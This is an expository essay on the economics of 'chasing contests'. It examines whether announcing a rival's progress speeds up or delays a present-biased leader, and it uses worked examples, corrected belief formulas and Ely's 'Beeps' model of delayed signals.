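# Announcing a Rival's Progress in a Race: Whether It Speeds Up or Delays the Leader's Effort

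## The race, the two contestants and the choice to announce

A chasing contest is a race for a prize in which one contestant starts ahead and the other has to catch up. Game theorists study how much work each contestant does, when they do it, and how an organiser can influence this. For example, a doctoral student may have early results on a long project but keep putting off the rest. The supervisor may find it too costly to offer more money or draw up a better contract, but can hire a research assistant to start the same project from scratch and reward whoever finishes first. When the assistant gets a first result some months later, the supervisor has to decide whether to tell the student.

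Telling the student that the assistant has caught up may get the student working, since the student no longer has a lead. But a student who knows that the supervisor always passes on such news can infer from silence that the assistant has no result yet, so there is no hurry. This silence reassures the student in every race until the news arrives, and in some races it never does.

Chen and Liu (2024), in *Chasing Contests*, model this choice, using as examples the student and the assistant, as well as experienced programmers and researchers who coast on past work when a new project comes along. Economists usually propose to even up a lopsided race by excluding strong contestants, capping effort, or giving head starts and handicaps. Chen and Liu ask how much the organiser can achieve with information alone. They find that announcing the chaser's progress makes the leader start earlier on average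 when the deadline is distant, but can delay the start when the deadline is close and the leader procrastinates only mildly.

### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

Progress in the model comes in breakthroughs, which arrive at random. While a contestant works, breakthroughs follow a Poisson process with a constant rate λ (lambda) per unit of time, so the chance of one in a very short stretch dt is λ·dt. A contestant who is not working has no chance of a breakthrough. Over a working time t, the chance of no breakthrough is e^(−λt), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).

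If λ is 1 per year, a breakthrough takes a year of work on average. The chance of success is then 39% after six months of work, 63% after one year and 86% after two. The second year adds much less than the first because in most cases the breakthrough comes in the first year.

A contestant who needs two breakthroughs has a 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt) chance of making both within a working time t, which is 26% for one year and 59% for two. A head start of one breakthrough raises these chances to 63% and 86%, so it matters more when time is short.

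The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it means that someone who has worked for eleven months without a result is no closer to one than on the first day. Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption about a different contest in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, and point out that it leaves no room for knowledge to accumulate. Real research is hardly like that. But the assumption simplifies the question, because the chaser has no half-finished work to report and the organiser has exactly one piece of news to pass on or keep back.

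### The rules of the race

Winning takes two breakthroughs, one after the other. The leader starts with one and the chaser with none. The first to reach two receives the prize v, and the race ends. If both reach two at the same instant, they split the prize. If neither has two by the deadline T, neither receives anything.

At every moment before that, each contestant either works, at a cost of c per unit of time, or does not. A contestant may start late but cannot resume after stopping. Chen and Liu concede that this last rule makes the model somewhat less general, because if contestants could re-enter, the leader's best plan would switch between working and idling infinitely many times. They also use the same λ for both contestants and both breakthroughs.

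The chaser needs two breakthroughs, each costing c/λ in effort on average, so Chen and Liu assume that λv is at least 2c. If λ and c both equal 1, the prize v must be at least 2. With a smaller prize, the chaser would never begin and the leader would face no competition.

Neither contestant discounts the future in the ordinary way, as a saver does by preferring a hundred pounds today to a hundred next year. Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, in *Dynamic Development Contests*, make the same simplification in a similar two-stage race between suppliers, on the grounds that discounting complicates the formulas and adds no insight. Chen and Liu's leader does, however, have a present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate costs, while the chaser does not.

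### What each contestant can see

The organiser chooses between two rules. In a public contest, the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough as soon as it happens. In a hidden contest, the organiser announces nothing until somebody wins or time runs out. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses "public" and "hidden" for the same two extremes, in contests where nobody knows at the outset whether the innovation is possible.

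Both contestants always see their own breakthroughs, and both know from the start that the leader has one. The leader's next breakthrough would end the race, so until then the leader has exactly one. The chaser therefore knows the exact score under either rule.

The rule affects only what the leader knows. In a public contest, the leader also knows the score. The chaser has no breakthrough until there is an alarm, and after it the two are level. In a hidden contest, the leader knows only that the race has not ended, and must estimate how likely it is that the chaser has no breakthrough or is one step from winning. Under either rule, neither contestant is told how hard the other is working.

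The rule can affect the chaser even though the chaser learns nothing extra from an announcement. The chaser knows that the leader will hear the announcement and may start working because of it, which would make a first breakthrough worth less to the chaser.

### Why the organiser has to be bound by the rule

Chen and Liu assume commitment, meaning that the organiser fixes the announcement rule before the race and cannot depart from it. They need this assumption because a supervisor without such a constraint could falsely hint that the assistant had found a result whenever the student was idling. A student who realised this would ignore the supervisor's hints, even true ones, and would find the supervisor's silence just as hard to interpret.

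Khorasani and colleagues have their organiser state the policy at the outset for the same reason, because contestants must be able to interpret both news and the lack of it. Ely and colleagues find that, in their setting, if the organiser cannot credibly promise truthful feedback, the best contest gives no feedback, runs to a fixed date, and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. Chen and Liu take a name for one part of the alarm's effect from Ely's *Beeps* (2017), which is also about the power of a promised signal.

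### What a contestant stands to gain, and what counts as a solution

A contestant deciding whether to work now has to weigh doing so against the value of the rest of the race. Economists call this value the continuation payoff. It equals the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it from this point on, minus the effort the contestant still expects to put in.

Chen and Liu find that if the chaser is out of the race and the leader works without a break from time t to the deadline, the leader's continuation payoff is (1 − e^(−λ(T−t))) × (v − c/λ). The first factor is the probability of success in the time left, and the second is the prize minus the average cost of a breakthrough. If the chaser has drawn level and both work to the end, each wins with probability ½(1 − e^(−2λ(T−t))), which replaces the first factor.

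With a prize of 4, a cost of 1 per year, λ equal to 1 per year and one year left, the leader can expect to gain 1.90 if the chaser is out of the race. If the chaser is level and working, the leader's expected gain is 1.30, nearly a third less. In the model, an alarm affects the leader by reducing the continuation payoff that holding off work would preserve.

The leader's best plan depends on the chaser's, and vice versa. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither contestant would gain by changing plans alone. Chen and Liu use a demanding version called Markov perfect equilibrium. Each contestant's plan may depend only on the time and on the breakthroughs that contestant knows about, and it must be the best reply to the other's plan at every moment of the race, including moments the contestants did not expect to reach.

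They find exactly one equilibrium of a particular form under each rule. The leader idles until a starting time and then works without stopping. The chaser works from the beginning and gives up at a stopping time if it has had no breakthrough by then; otherwise it works to the end. In a public contest, the leader plans two starting times, one that applies after an alarm and a later one if no alarm sounds.

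### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Announcing could help in at least four senses: the leader starts sooner, the leader wins more often, the chaser keeps trying for longer, or someone is more likely to finish the project. The table gives the chances in a race with λ = 1 per year and a one-year deadline. The working times are illustrations, not equilibrium plans.

| Who works | Leader wins | Chaser wins | Nobody finishes |
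|---|---|---|---|
| Leader all year, chaser never | 63.2% | 0% | 36.8% |
| Both all year | 58.1% | 14.8% | 27.1% |
| Leader after six months, chaser all year | 32.8% | 22.6% | 44.6% |
| Leader after five months, chaser never | 44.2% | 0% | 55.8% |

When the leader works all year, a chaser who also works lowers the leader's chance of winning from 63% to 58% but raises the chance of a finished project from 63% to 73%. This is good for a supervisor who cares about the project but bad for the leading student.

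The two races with a late start are harder to compare. If a policy change moved the leader's start from six months to five but also drove the chaser out, the leader would start sooner and win more often (44% against 33%). But the chance that anybody finishes would fall from 55% to 44%, which an organiser would miss by looking only at when the leader starts.

In a public contest, the leader starts early in races where an alarm sounds early and late in races where none does, so Chen and Liu compare the leader's average starting time with the single starting time in the hidden contest. But leaders with the same average starting time can have different chances of success. With no chaser, a leader who starts immediately in half of races and after ten months in the other half succeeds in 39% of them, while one who always starts after five months succeeds in 44%, although both start after five months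 on average.

The chaser's stopping time is the point at which a chaser who has had no breakthrough gives up. It can differ from the time the chaser spends working, because a chaser who gets a first breakthrough before the stopping time continues past that point, and some races end sooner.

Chen and Liu's organiser wants the leader to start earlier and the chaser to stop later, and they compare the two rules on both measures. These goals suit a supervisor with an idle student. Other work on announcements in contests uses different objectives, which makes the results hard to compare. Halac and colleagues maximise the probability that somebody obtains the innovation. Khorasani and colleagues minimise the expected time until the project is complete. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir compare a real-time leaderboard with a contest that announces only the final result,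 and they consider both the chance of finishing and the time it takes. Ely and colleagues maximise total effort, and their organiser values a contestant's work even after that contestant has succeeded.

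## Why a leader who is ahead puts off work

The leader needs only one more breakthrough to win a prize worth more than the effort of winning it, yet still starts late. Chen and Liu attribute the delay to the leader's present bias.

Economists measure this bias by a weight β (beta), below 1, that a person puts on everything in the future. Suppose a student with β = 3/7 has a day's work that takes 7 units of effort and will eventually bring a benefit of 21. Doing it today is worth 9 − 7 = 2 to the student, so it is worth doing. But planning to do it tomorrow is worth 9 − 3 = 6, because β then reduces the effort as well as the benefit. The student therefore puts the work off, and tomorrow faces the same choice and puts it off again. A student with β = 1 would gain 14 either way and would have no reason to wait.

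### A present that lasts an instant

The example treats "now" as a day, but a race in continuous time has no natural unit. Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, deal with this by letting the present last for a random time. It ends at a constant rate η (eta), so it lasts 1/η on average, and then a new "self" with the same bias takes over for its own present. They then let η grow without limit, so that each present shrinks to an instant. Effort at this instant counts in full, and everything afterwards is multiplied by β.

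The bias still affects behaviour because whoever decides at a given moment treats that moment as the present. But each self gives extra weight to its own effort only for a period of zero length, so the extra weight adds nothing to a total over the whole race. Harris and Laibson, who apply their model to saving and spending, can therefore judge a person's welfare by a single standard that leaves out β.

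Chen and Liu assume the leader has this form of present bias. They treat the prize as a future benefit even if the leader wins it now, so the leader always weights it by β.

### When it pays to work now

Consider a leader deciding whether to work for a very short stretch dt. The effort costs c·dt, at full weight. With probability λ·dt it produces the last breakthrough and the prize v, which the leader values at βv. But winning also ends the race, so the leader gives up the continuation payoff U, valued at βU. Working is worthwhile if

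βλv ≥ c + βλU.

The last term is the reason to wait. A breakthrough now adds only v − U to what the leader already expects, because without it the leader might still win later. When plenty of time remains, U is large, so a breakthrough now adds little. The leader can expect to earn most of the prize through later effort, which feels less burdensome than effort today. As the deadline approaches, U falls, and a missed breakthrough becomes harder to make up for.

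The example from here on is the same two-year race (T = 2), in which breakthroughs arrive at a rate of one per year of work (λ = 1), a year's effort costs 1, the prize is 29/9 (about 3.22), and the leader's β is 3/7. The left side of the condition is then 1.38. If there is no chaser and the leader would otherwise work from the next moment to the deadline, U is 1.92 at the start and the right side is 1.82, so the leader idles. After one year, U has fallen to 1.40 and the right side to 1.60, which is still more than the left side. The leader works once U is 0.89 or less.

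### When a lone leader starts

For a leader with no rival, U is (1 − e^(−λ(T−t))) × (v − c/λ). Putting this into the working condition and rearranging gives

1 − e^(−λ(T−t)) ≤ δ, where δ = (βλv − c)/(βλv − βc).

The leader idles as long as the chance of finishing in the remaining time is above δ (delta), and starts when it has fallen to δ. Solving for t gives the starting time

T − (1/λ) ln(1/(1−δ)),

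or zero if this is negative. In the example δ is 0.4 and the lone leader starts at 2 − ln(1/0.6), or about 1.489 years. That is nearly eighteen months of idling followed by about six months of work.

The leader therefore has a 40% chance of finishing, compared with 86% if it had started at time zero. By Harris and Laibson's standard, which leaves out β, the delay cuts the leader's expected gain from 1.92 to 0.89. A later deadline would not help, because the time the leader spends working depends only on λ and δ. With three years instead of two, the leader would idle for another year and still have a 40% chance of finishing. An organiser could make the leader start immediately by setting the deadline at about six months, but the chance of success would still be no more than 40%.

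Chen and Liu introduce δ to measure how severe the leader's bias is, but δ rises as the bias weakens, so "patience index" would be a clearer name. δ also depends on the prize and the cost of effort, so two leaders with the same β can have different values of δ. The table varies only β.

| β | δ | Lone leader starts after | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 1.895 years | 10% |
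| 3/7 | 0.40 | 1.489 years | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.796 years | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.103 years | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |

If β is below 9/29 (about 0.31), the leader never works, because a breakthrough would not be worth the effort even when there is no time left to wait for another.

A second index, φ (phi), equals c/(λv − c), which is 0.45 in the example. It increases as the cost of effort rises relative to the prize. It doesn't affect the lone leader's decision, but it helps determine how long a chaser keeps trying.

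### Whether the leader foresees the delay

Chen and Liu assume a sophisticated leader, who knows that the bias will persist. They find that a naive leader, who expects to be free of it from the next moment on, starts work at the same time as the sophisticated one.

Chen and Liu's working condition fits a naive leader better than a sophisticated one. It uses the same U whether or not the leader works at this instant, which is right for someone who expects to start a moment later anyway. A sophisticated leader at the beginning of the example knows that waiting means idling until 1.489 years, with an expected gain of 0.89. Starting now would be worth 1.92, because a contestant in this model cannot resume after stopping, and later selves would rather continue than quit for good. A sophisticated leader should therefore start now to commit the later selves to working, but Chen and Liu's comparison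 leaves this out. Their result is most convincing for a leader who always expects to begin very soon, as procrastinators often say they do.

### How much bias it takes

When β = 1, the leader works if λ(v − U) ≥ c. This condition always holds because U can never exceed v − c/λ, so the leader starts at once, however distant the deadline. A rival does not change this, since competition can only lower U. An announcement therefore cannot make this leader start earlier.

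People's present bias is usually milder than in the example. In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies. They estimate β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). They find that the bias for real effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as consumption.

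At β = 0.75, the lone leader in the example would put off work for only about five weeks, and at any value above about 0.77 the leader would start immediately. The value of 3/7 makes the effects easy to see but is well outside the range of these averages. Moderate bias matters more in longer races. With β = 0.75 and a five-year deadline, the leader would idle for 3.1 years, because the time spent working stays at 1.9 years.

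The averages may also understate the leader's present bias. In an experiment, Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence of a decision was certain. This applies to the leader's choice, since the effort is certain and only the prize is in doubt.

### Other reasons for a late start

Chen and Liu conclude that a late start requires a fixed deadline but not present bias. If they are right, the case for alarming a leader does not depend on assuming that the leader is present-biased.

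Chen and Liu's first candidate explanation is a fixed cost of starting, which researchers on organisations associate with inertia. They argue that a leader without present bias would also wait if faced with such a cost, but this does not follow if the cost is incurred only once. The cost is the same no matter when work begins, so waiting saves nothing and uses up time. In the example, a leader with β = 1 and a starting cost F would gain 1.92 − F by starting at once and 1.40 − F by starting after a year. This leader starts immediately if F is below 1.92 and never starts if it is above. Chen and Liu get a delay because they subtract the one-off cost from the gain per unit of time, as if the leader incurred it continuously.

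Late payment is a sounder explanation. Suppose the organiser pays the prize only at the deadline, as a company might pay its best salesperson a bonus at the end of the year, and contestants discount the future in the ordinary way at a rate ρ (rho). An early breakthrough then brings the money no sooner than a late one, but early effort weighs more than late effort. A single contestant starts at

T − (1/(λ+ρ)) ln[λ((λ+ρ)v − c)/(ρc)],

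or at zero if this is negative. Chen and Liu state a version for n identical contestants, but it is exact only for n = 1, because they compare working with a moment in which the rivals cannot win either.

Discounting can cause a real delay, but only if the discount rate ρ is high or the prize is paid far in the future. With the example's prize, cost and two-year deadline, a contestant without present bias waits only if ρ is above about 25% a year. At 50%, the contestant starts after 0.64 years. At a more ordinary 10%, the contestant delays only if the deadline is more than 2.9 years away.

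Chen and Liu also try a less drastic present bias, in which the present lasts for some time before the future begins. They find that the late start disappears, and a lone contestant who needs one breakthrough works from the beginning whenever λv is at least c, however small β is. But this version also counts a prize won during the present at full weight. If the prize always carried the weight β, as in their main model, the example's leader would still idle at first even with a present lasting one day on average. The late start therefore depends mainly on the reward feeling remote at the moment of success, and does not require an infinitely short present. That remoteness seems reasonable to assume for a doctoral student whose reward is a career, but less so for someone who is paid on the spot.

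People may also put off work because they expect to have more free time later than they will. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2019) study this optimism as an alternative explanation to present bias in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* A student who wrongly expects a quiet spring might still react to news of a rival's progress, but the news would not correct that expectation.

### Firms that put off research

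Chen and Liu suggest that the leader could be a firm whose managers favour current revenue over long-term research. In their sketch, the firm divides its time between marketing, which earns z per unit of time, and research, which might produce a lasting advantage worth v. Two board members, one focused on current sales and the other on long-term growth, agree on the split. If the long-term member's weight in the decision is γ, the firm does research when γλv ≥ z + γλU. This is the leader's condition for working, with γ in place of β and lost revenue in place of the cost of effort. *Chasing Contests* likens β to the short-term member's bargaining power, but a higher weight favours research in the algebra, so the weight must belong to the long-term member.

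The algebra gives some reason to apply the model to firms, since a two-member board can procrastinate even if neither member ever changes their mind. Chen and Liu's historical example, Nokia, is weaker support. Nokia was slow to respond to smartphones because of growing bureaucracy and a fear of destabilising its main products. It lost ground to Apple and the makers of Android phones, and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

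Nokia is an example of a leader that fell behind, but its case does not test the model. A company may delay because it fears damaging its existing business, even without present bias. The smartphone race also had no set end date, and Nokia was not clearly one breakthrough from winning it. Its rivals' phones were on public sale, so their progress was highly visible, yet Nokia still reacted slowly. If anything, the case suggests that an incumbent may be unable to speed up when it learns of a rival's progress.

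### Rivals and teammates as a remedy

A supervisor who hires an assistant hopes that another person's presence will end procrastination. Research on present-biased people who work alongside others partly supports this idea.

Cerrone (2020), in *Doing It When Others Do*, models people who would rather do an unpleasant task in company. Company can reduce their procrastination or make it worse. Someone paired with a worse procrastinator may even act sooner, to avoid the temptation of putting the task off together. Hattori (2026), in *Self-Starters Are Leaders*, also finds that teammates can help or hurt, in this case through guilt. Team members feel most guilty when they alone break a joint plan and least guilty when everyone does, so a team of equally biased people can keep putting off the work. A "self-starter", who works whatever the partner does, can get the team to start.

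Like Hattori's self-starter, the chaser in the race works from the beginning without waiting for the leader. But in Chen and Liu's model, the chaser matters to the leader only because it might take the prize, and the leader feels no guilt and takes no pleasure in company.

Chakraborty and Fenig (2022), in *From Me to We*, tested the effect of other people directly. They recruited just under 600 online workers for three days of tedious tasks and randomly assigned them to individual pay, cooperative team pay or competitive team pay. Workers in both kinds of team did more on the first day, when less procrastination should show up, than those paid individually. Contrary to the theoretical predictions, the cooperative teams did best overall. From a structural analysis, they conclude that teams both strengthened workers' own motivation and weakened their tendency to delay. A supervisor who wants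 to get a student started might therefore do better to make the assistant a partner than a rival.

Under competitive pay, workers produced more when they could observe and react to one another's efforts. This is the experiment's most relevant finding on announcing progress, and it favours openness. But these workers had no head start that would let them relax, and they could see one another's effort continuously. A leader who waits for news of a breakthrough learns nothing about the chaser's progress until the first one happens.

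## What the leader infers when nothing is announced

In a hidden contest, a doctoral student cannot tell whether the assistant is stuck or got a first result months ago, so the student has to choose one starting time for both cases.

In a public contest, the student can choose a different time for each. The leader in the running two-year example starts once the chance of winning by working until the deadline has fallen to δ, which is 0.40. If an alarm has sounded, the contestants are level, and the leader's chance falls to 0.40 at 1.195 years. If no alarm has sounded by then, the chaser has given up, so the reassured leader waits until 1.489 years, as a lone leader would. Chen and Liu prove that the single starting time in the hidden contest lies between these two, and that it equals the later one only if the chaser never tries.

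In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find a similar loss of flexibility in a race without a deadline. Two firms can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. If they can see each other's discoveries, and the search is neither very quick nor very slow, each firm searches until its rival finds the new technology and then falls back on the old one. If discoveries are private, each firm, like the leader in a hidden contest, can respond to the passing of time but not to its rival's breakthrough. Depending on the conditions, the firms either keep searching or, after some time, move part of their resources to the old technology.

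### The leader's chance of winning

Let w = 1 − e^(−λ(T−t)) be the chance that the leader makes a breakthrough in the time left. Let p be the probability that the chaser already has one breakthrough, and suppose that a chaser with none has given up.

If the chaser has given up, the leader wins with probability w. If the chaser has drawn level, imagine that both work until the deadline whatever happens. With probability w², both make a breakthrough, and in half of these cases the chaser's comes first. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore

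w − p·w²/2.

The leader starts when this chance has fallen to δ, just as a lone leader does. The starting time is the reassured leader's if p is 0, the alarmed leader's if p is 1, and between the two for any belief in between. This part of Chen and Liu's result therefore does not depend on how the leader arrives at p.

### How likely it is that the chaser has drawn level

In the January 2025 revision of their paper, Chen and Liu set the probability p to 1 − e^(−λt) while the chaser is still trying for a first breakthrough, and hold it at 1 − e^(−λy) after the chaser's stopping time y. They describe p as falling until y and constant afterwards, but 1 − e^(−λt) rises with t.

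The formula also needs a correction. It gives the chance that the chaser has made at least one breakthrough, which includes races the chaser has already won. A leader still in the race can rule those out, because the organiser would have announced the win.

Suppose there are 1,000 races with λ = 1 per year in which the leader has not yet started. After one year, the chaser has no breakthrough in 368 of them, exactly one in another 368, and two in the remaining 264, which are over. The chaser has drawn level in half of the 736 races still running, so the leader should put the probability at 50%. The formula 1 − e^(−λt) gives 63% because it also counts the 264 finished races.

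The table continues the count for a chaser who gives up at 1.231 years if it has no breakthrough by then.

| Years elapsed | Chaser has none | Chaser has one | Chaser has won | Updated belief | Chen and Liu's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 607 | 303 | 90 | 33% | 39% |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 264 | 50% | 63% |
| 1.231 | 292 | 359 | 349 | 55% | 71% |
| 1.398 | 292 | 304 | 404 | 51% | 71% |

The general formula follows from the same count. While the chaser is still trying for its first breakthrough, the chance that it has none by time t is e^(−λt), and the chance that it has exactly one is λt·e^(−λt). Dividing the chance of exactly one by the sum of the two gives

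p = λt/(1 + λt).

After y, a chaser with no breakthrough has stopped, so the chance of none stays at e^(−λy). To have exactly one at a later time t, the chaser must have made it at some moment s before y and then worked from s to t without another. The probability density for each s is λe^(−λs) × e^(−λ(t−s)), which simplifies to λe^(−λt). This is the same for every s, so adding it up from 0 to y gives λy·e^(−λt). Dividing by the total chance that the race is still running gives

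p = λy·e^(−λ(t−y))/(1 + λy·e^(−λ(t−y))).

This belief falls as t increases. Some chasers with one breakthrough keep working and win, which ends the race, while those with none have given up and cannot win. The longer the race continues after y, the more likely it is that the chaser has given up. The formula still holds after the leader starts work, because the leader's own failure to win so far is equally likely whether or not the chaser has given up.

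Bimpikis and colleagues use the updated belief in their own two-stage contest, whose stages can have different completion rates, λ and μ. Let q be the belief that a rival has finished the first stage, and x the rival's effort on that stage. Then q changes at the rate (1 − q)(λx − μq). The term λx raises the belief because a rival who works may succeed. The term μq lowers it because a rival in the second stage might already have won, and this one hasn't. Once the rival stops working on the first stage, x is zero and the belief can only fall. When the two rates are equal, their solution for q becomes λt/(1 + λt).

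Their contestants, however, may drop out if they have not finished the first stage and think a rival probably has, because the prize looks out of reach. The leader in a chasing contest needs only one more breakthrough, so the same suspicion is a reason to start work.

### Why the chaser keeps trying for longer

A chaser with no breakthrough gives up when a first one is no longer worth its average cost in effort, c/λ. Its worth depends on how soon the leader will start. If the chaser makes its first breakthrough at y and the leader starts at a later time x, the chaser works unopposed from y to x and then competes on equal terms until the deadline. Its chance of winning is

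1 − e^(−λ(x−y)) + e^(−λ(x−y)) × ½(1 − e^(−2λ(T−x))).

The value of the first breakthrough is this chance times v − c/λ, so the chaser stops when the chance falls to φ, which is 0.45 in the example.

In the public contest, an alarm before 1.195 years would make the leader start at 1.195 years. The chaser gives up at 1.108 years, when its chance of winning after a first breakthrough has fallen to 0.45. A first breakthrough is then worth exactly 1.00 to the chaser, which equals the average cost of the effort needed to get it under either rule. In the hidden contest, the leader would not start until 1.398 years if it held the updated belief. A first breakthrough at 1.108 years would then give the chaser about three and a half months unopposed instead of one, raising its value to 1.14. The chaser therefore continues until 1.231 years, about six weeks longer than in the public contest.

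Chen and Liu prove that a chaser never stops earlier in a hidden contest than in a public one. An alarm can only make the leader start competing sooner, so a first breakthrough is worth at least as much to the chaser if the organiser keeps it secret. The chaser stops at the same time in both contests if the hidden contest's leader would already be working when the chaser considers giving up, because an alarm could not then make the leader start any sooner. With the example's prize and cost, the chaser stops at 0.849 years in that case.

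Whether the chaser enters the race can depend on secrecy. If the deadline in the example were ten months instead of two years, the chaser would never start in a public contest but would try for a little over five weeks in a hidden one. This difference arises for any deadline between about 0.72 and 0.89 years. Below that range, the chaser stays out of both contests, and the leader in the hidden contest waits as long as a lone leader would.

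### Solving for the two plans

The leader's starting time and the chaser's stopping time depend on each other. If the chaser tries for longer, it is more likely to have drawn level, and the leader starts earlier. If the leader starts later, the chaser tries for longer. In equilibrium, x and y must satisfy both conditions:

w − p·w²/2 = δ, where w = 1 − e^(−λ(T−x))

1 − e^(−λ(x−y)) × ½(1 + e^(−2λ(T−x))) = φ

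The second line sets a shorter form of the chaser's chance of winning equal to φ. The example uses λ = 1, T = 2, δ = 0.4 and φ = 0.45. Chen and Liu's formula for the belief has 1 − e^(−y) in place of p. When the leader starts, the updated belief is y·e^(−(x−y))/(1 + y·e^(−(x−y))).

| Belief used | p when the leader starts | Leader starts (years) | Chaser stops (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Liu's | 0.699 | 1.3445 | 1.2011 |
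| Updated | 0.510 | 1.3982 | 1.2311 |

Substitution confirms the updated solution. The leader starts with 0.6018 years remaining, so w is 0.452. The leader's chance of winning is then 0.452 − 0.510 × 0.452²/2 = 0.400, which equals δ. For the chaser, e^(−(x−y)) is 0.846 and ½(1 + e^(−2(T−x))) is 0.650, so 1 − 0.846 × 0.650 = 0.45, which equals φ.

The leader must also prefer waiting at every earlier moment. Before 1.195 years, the leader would wait even if certain that the chaser had drawn level, so no belief could justify starting then. Between 1.195 and 1.398 years, the leader's chance of winning is still above 0.4.

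### What the updated belief changes

When the leader updates its belief, it starts about 20 days later because it thinks the chaser is less likely to have drawn level. The chaser then tries for about 11 days longer because the leader waits longer to start.

The reason for starting changes too. Chen and Liu say the leader starts because, as time passes without news, it increasingly suspects that the chaser has made a breakthrough. In the example, the leader starts because time is running out, and its suspicion is already easing by then. Between 1.231 and 1.398 years, the probability that the chaser has drawn level falls from 55% to 51%, while the chance that the leader could make a breakthrough before the deadline falls from 54% to 45%.

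By the time the leader begins, the chaser has already won 404 of the 1,000 races. The leader has a 40% chance of winning each remaining race, or 24% overall. A lone leader who starts even later, at 1.489 years, wins 40% of the time.

The size of the correction depends on how strongly the leader procrastinates. The next table keeps everything in the example the same except β.

| β | Leader starts, Chen and Liu's belief | Leader starts, updated belief | Chaser stops, updated belief |
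|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.890 | 1.892 | 1.396 |
| 3/7 | 1.3445 | 1.398 | 1.231 |
| 0.6 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.849 |

With β at 0.6, the leader starts after about six weeks, before the chaser gives up, so the calculation must also allow for a chaser who has no breakthrough yet but could still get one. The two beliefs hardly differ that early, because few chasers have had time to make two breakthroughs. With β at 1/3, the beliefs differ a great deal, but the leader waits until so little time remains that even a chaser who has drawn level is unlikely to win. The correction matters most for values of β between these two.

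The table also fits Chen and Liu's finding that neither time gets later as δ rises. A more patient leader starts earlier, which leads the chaser to stop sooner, until the chaser's stopping time reaches its minimum of 0.849 years. The updated belief slightly widens the range of β in which secrecy keeps the chaser trying for longer, from values below 0.50 under Chen and Liu's belief to values below about 0.515.

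This correction doesn't apply to the public contest, because the leader there always knows the score. With the updated belief, secrecy is therefore less effective at getting the leader to work, and more effective at keeping the chaser in the race, than Chen and Liu's figures imply.

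## Ely's beeps: how the timing of a signal keeps someone working

Although silence lets the leader idle in a public contest, it keeps someone working in the opening example of Ely's *Beeps*, where the problem is how to make the silence last.

A worker is at a desk while e-mails arrive randomly at a constant rate λ. The worker cannot see the inbox without stopping work, and stops to check it once the probability that an e-mail is waiting rises above a threshold p*. A principal sees every arrival and wants the worker to keep working for as long as possible. The principal can influence the worker only with a beep, and the worker knows the rule that determines when it sounds.

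Suppose that one e-mail arrives per hour on average and that p* is 50%. If the computer never beeps, the worker's belief that an e-mail has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). This reaches p* at

t* = (1/λ) ln(1/(1−p*)),

which is 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes. The worker then stops to check.

If the computer beeps the moment an e-mail arrives, a worker who hears no beep knows that the inbox is empty. The worker carries on until the first e-mail, which takes an hour on average to arrive. But the worker doesn't need to be this certain, and would keep working even if they believed there was a 50% chance that an e-mail was waiting.

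Ely uses this slack by delaying the beep until t* after the e-mail arrives. The worker then works for an average of 1.69 hours, with one hour before the e-mail and 42 minutes between the e-mail and the beep.

Ely also considers a random beep, which sounds as soon as an e-mail arrives, but only for some e-mails. In the example, it works best when about 79% of e-mails trigger it.

| Rule | Average work | Still working after 1 hour | Still working after 2 hours |
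|---|---|---|---|
| Never beep | 0.69 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Beep at once | 1.00 hours | 37% | 14% |
| Beep at once for 79% of e-mails | 1.17 hours | 45% | 21% |
| Beep after a delay of t* | 1.69 hours | 74% | 27% |

### Why the delay is exactly t*

For the first 42 minutes, the delayed beep cannot sound, so the worker learns nothing and the belief climbs from zero to 50%. From then on, each moment of silence is informative. A worker who has heard nothing by time t knows that no e-mail had arrived by t − t*, because it would have set off a beep by now. The only e-mails that could be waiting are those from the last t* hours, and the probability of at least one in that period is

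1 − e^(−λt*) = p*.

The worker's belief therefore stays at p* until the beep, when it jumps to 1. A longer delay would let the belief pass p*, and the worker would check before any beep. The belief would settle below p* if the delay were shorter, and the worker would hear about the e-mail sooner than necessary.

No other rule can keep more people working than the delayed beep. Of 1,000 workers, an average of 368 have no e-mail after one hour. A worker stays at the desk only if the chance of an e-mail is at most 50%, so among those still working, the ones with an e-mail cannot outnumber the ones without. At most 736 can therefore be working, whatever messages the principal sends. The delayed beep reaches this limit at one hour and at every other time after t*, and before t* everyone is working.

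### The general method

The e-mail example is one case of a broader problem in which a principal watches something change at random and sends messages to influence a person's actions. Ely solves this broader problem by treating each message as a lottery over the person's beliefs. The principal can choose any lottery whose average equals the person's current belief. This restriction comes from Bayes' rule, since a person who understands the messages cannot expect them to raise or lower their belief on average.

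Let V(μ) be the value of the rest of the problem to the principal when the worker's belief is μ. The principal discounts the future at a rate r and receives u(μ) per unit of time, which is 1 while the worker works and 0 otherwise. Without a message, the belief rises at the rate λ(1 − μ). The best policy satisfies

rV(μ) = cav[u(μ) + V′(μ)·λ(1 − μ)].

The expression in brackets is the current payoff plus the change in V as the belief drifts. "Cav" stands for the concave envelope of that expression, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. A string stretched over the top of the graph would trace this curve. The curve's height at μ is the most the principal can get from any lottery with average μ.

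The shape of the envelope determines the policy. The principal should say nothing where the envelope touches the original curve, and should use a lottery between the two ends of the straight section where it runs straight above the curve. In the e-mail example, the envelope matches the curve up to p* and is a straight line from p* to 1.

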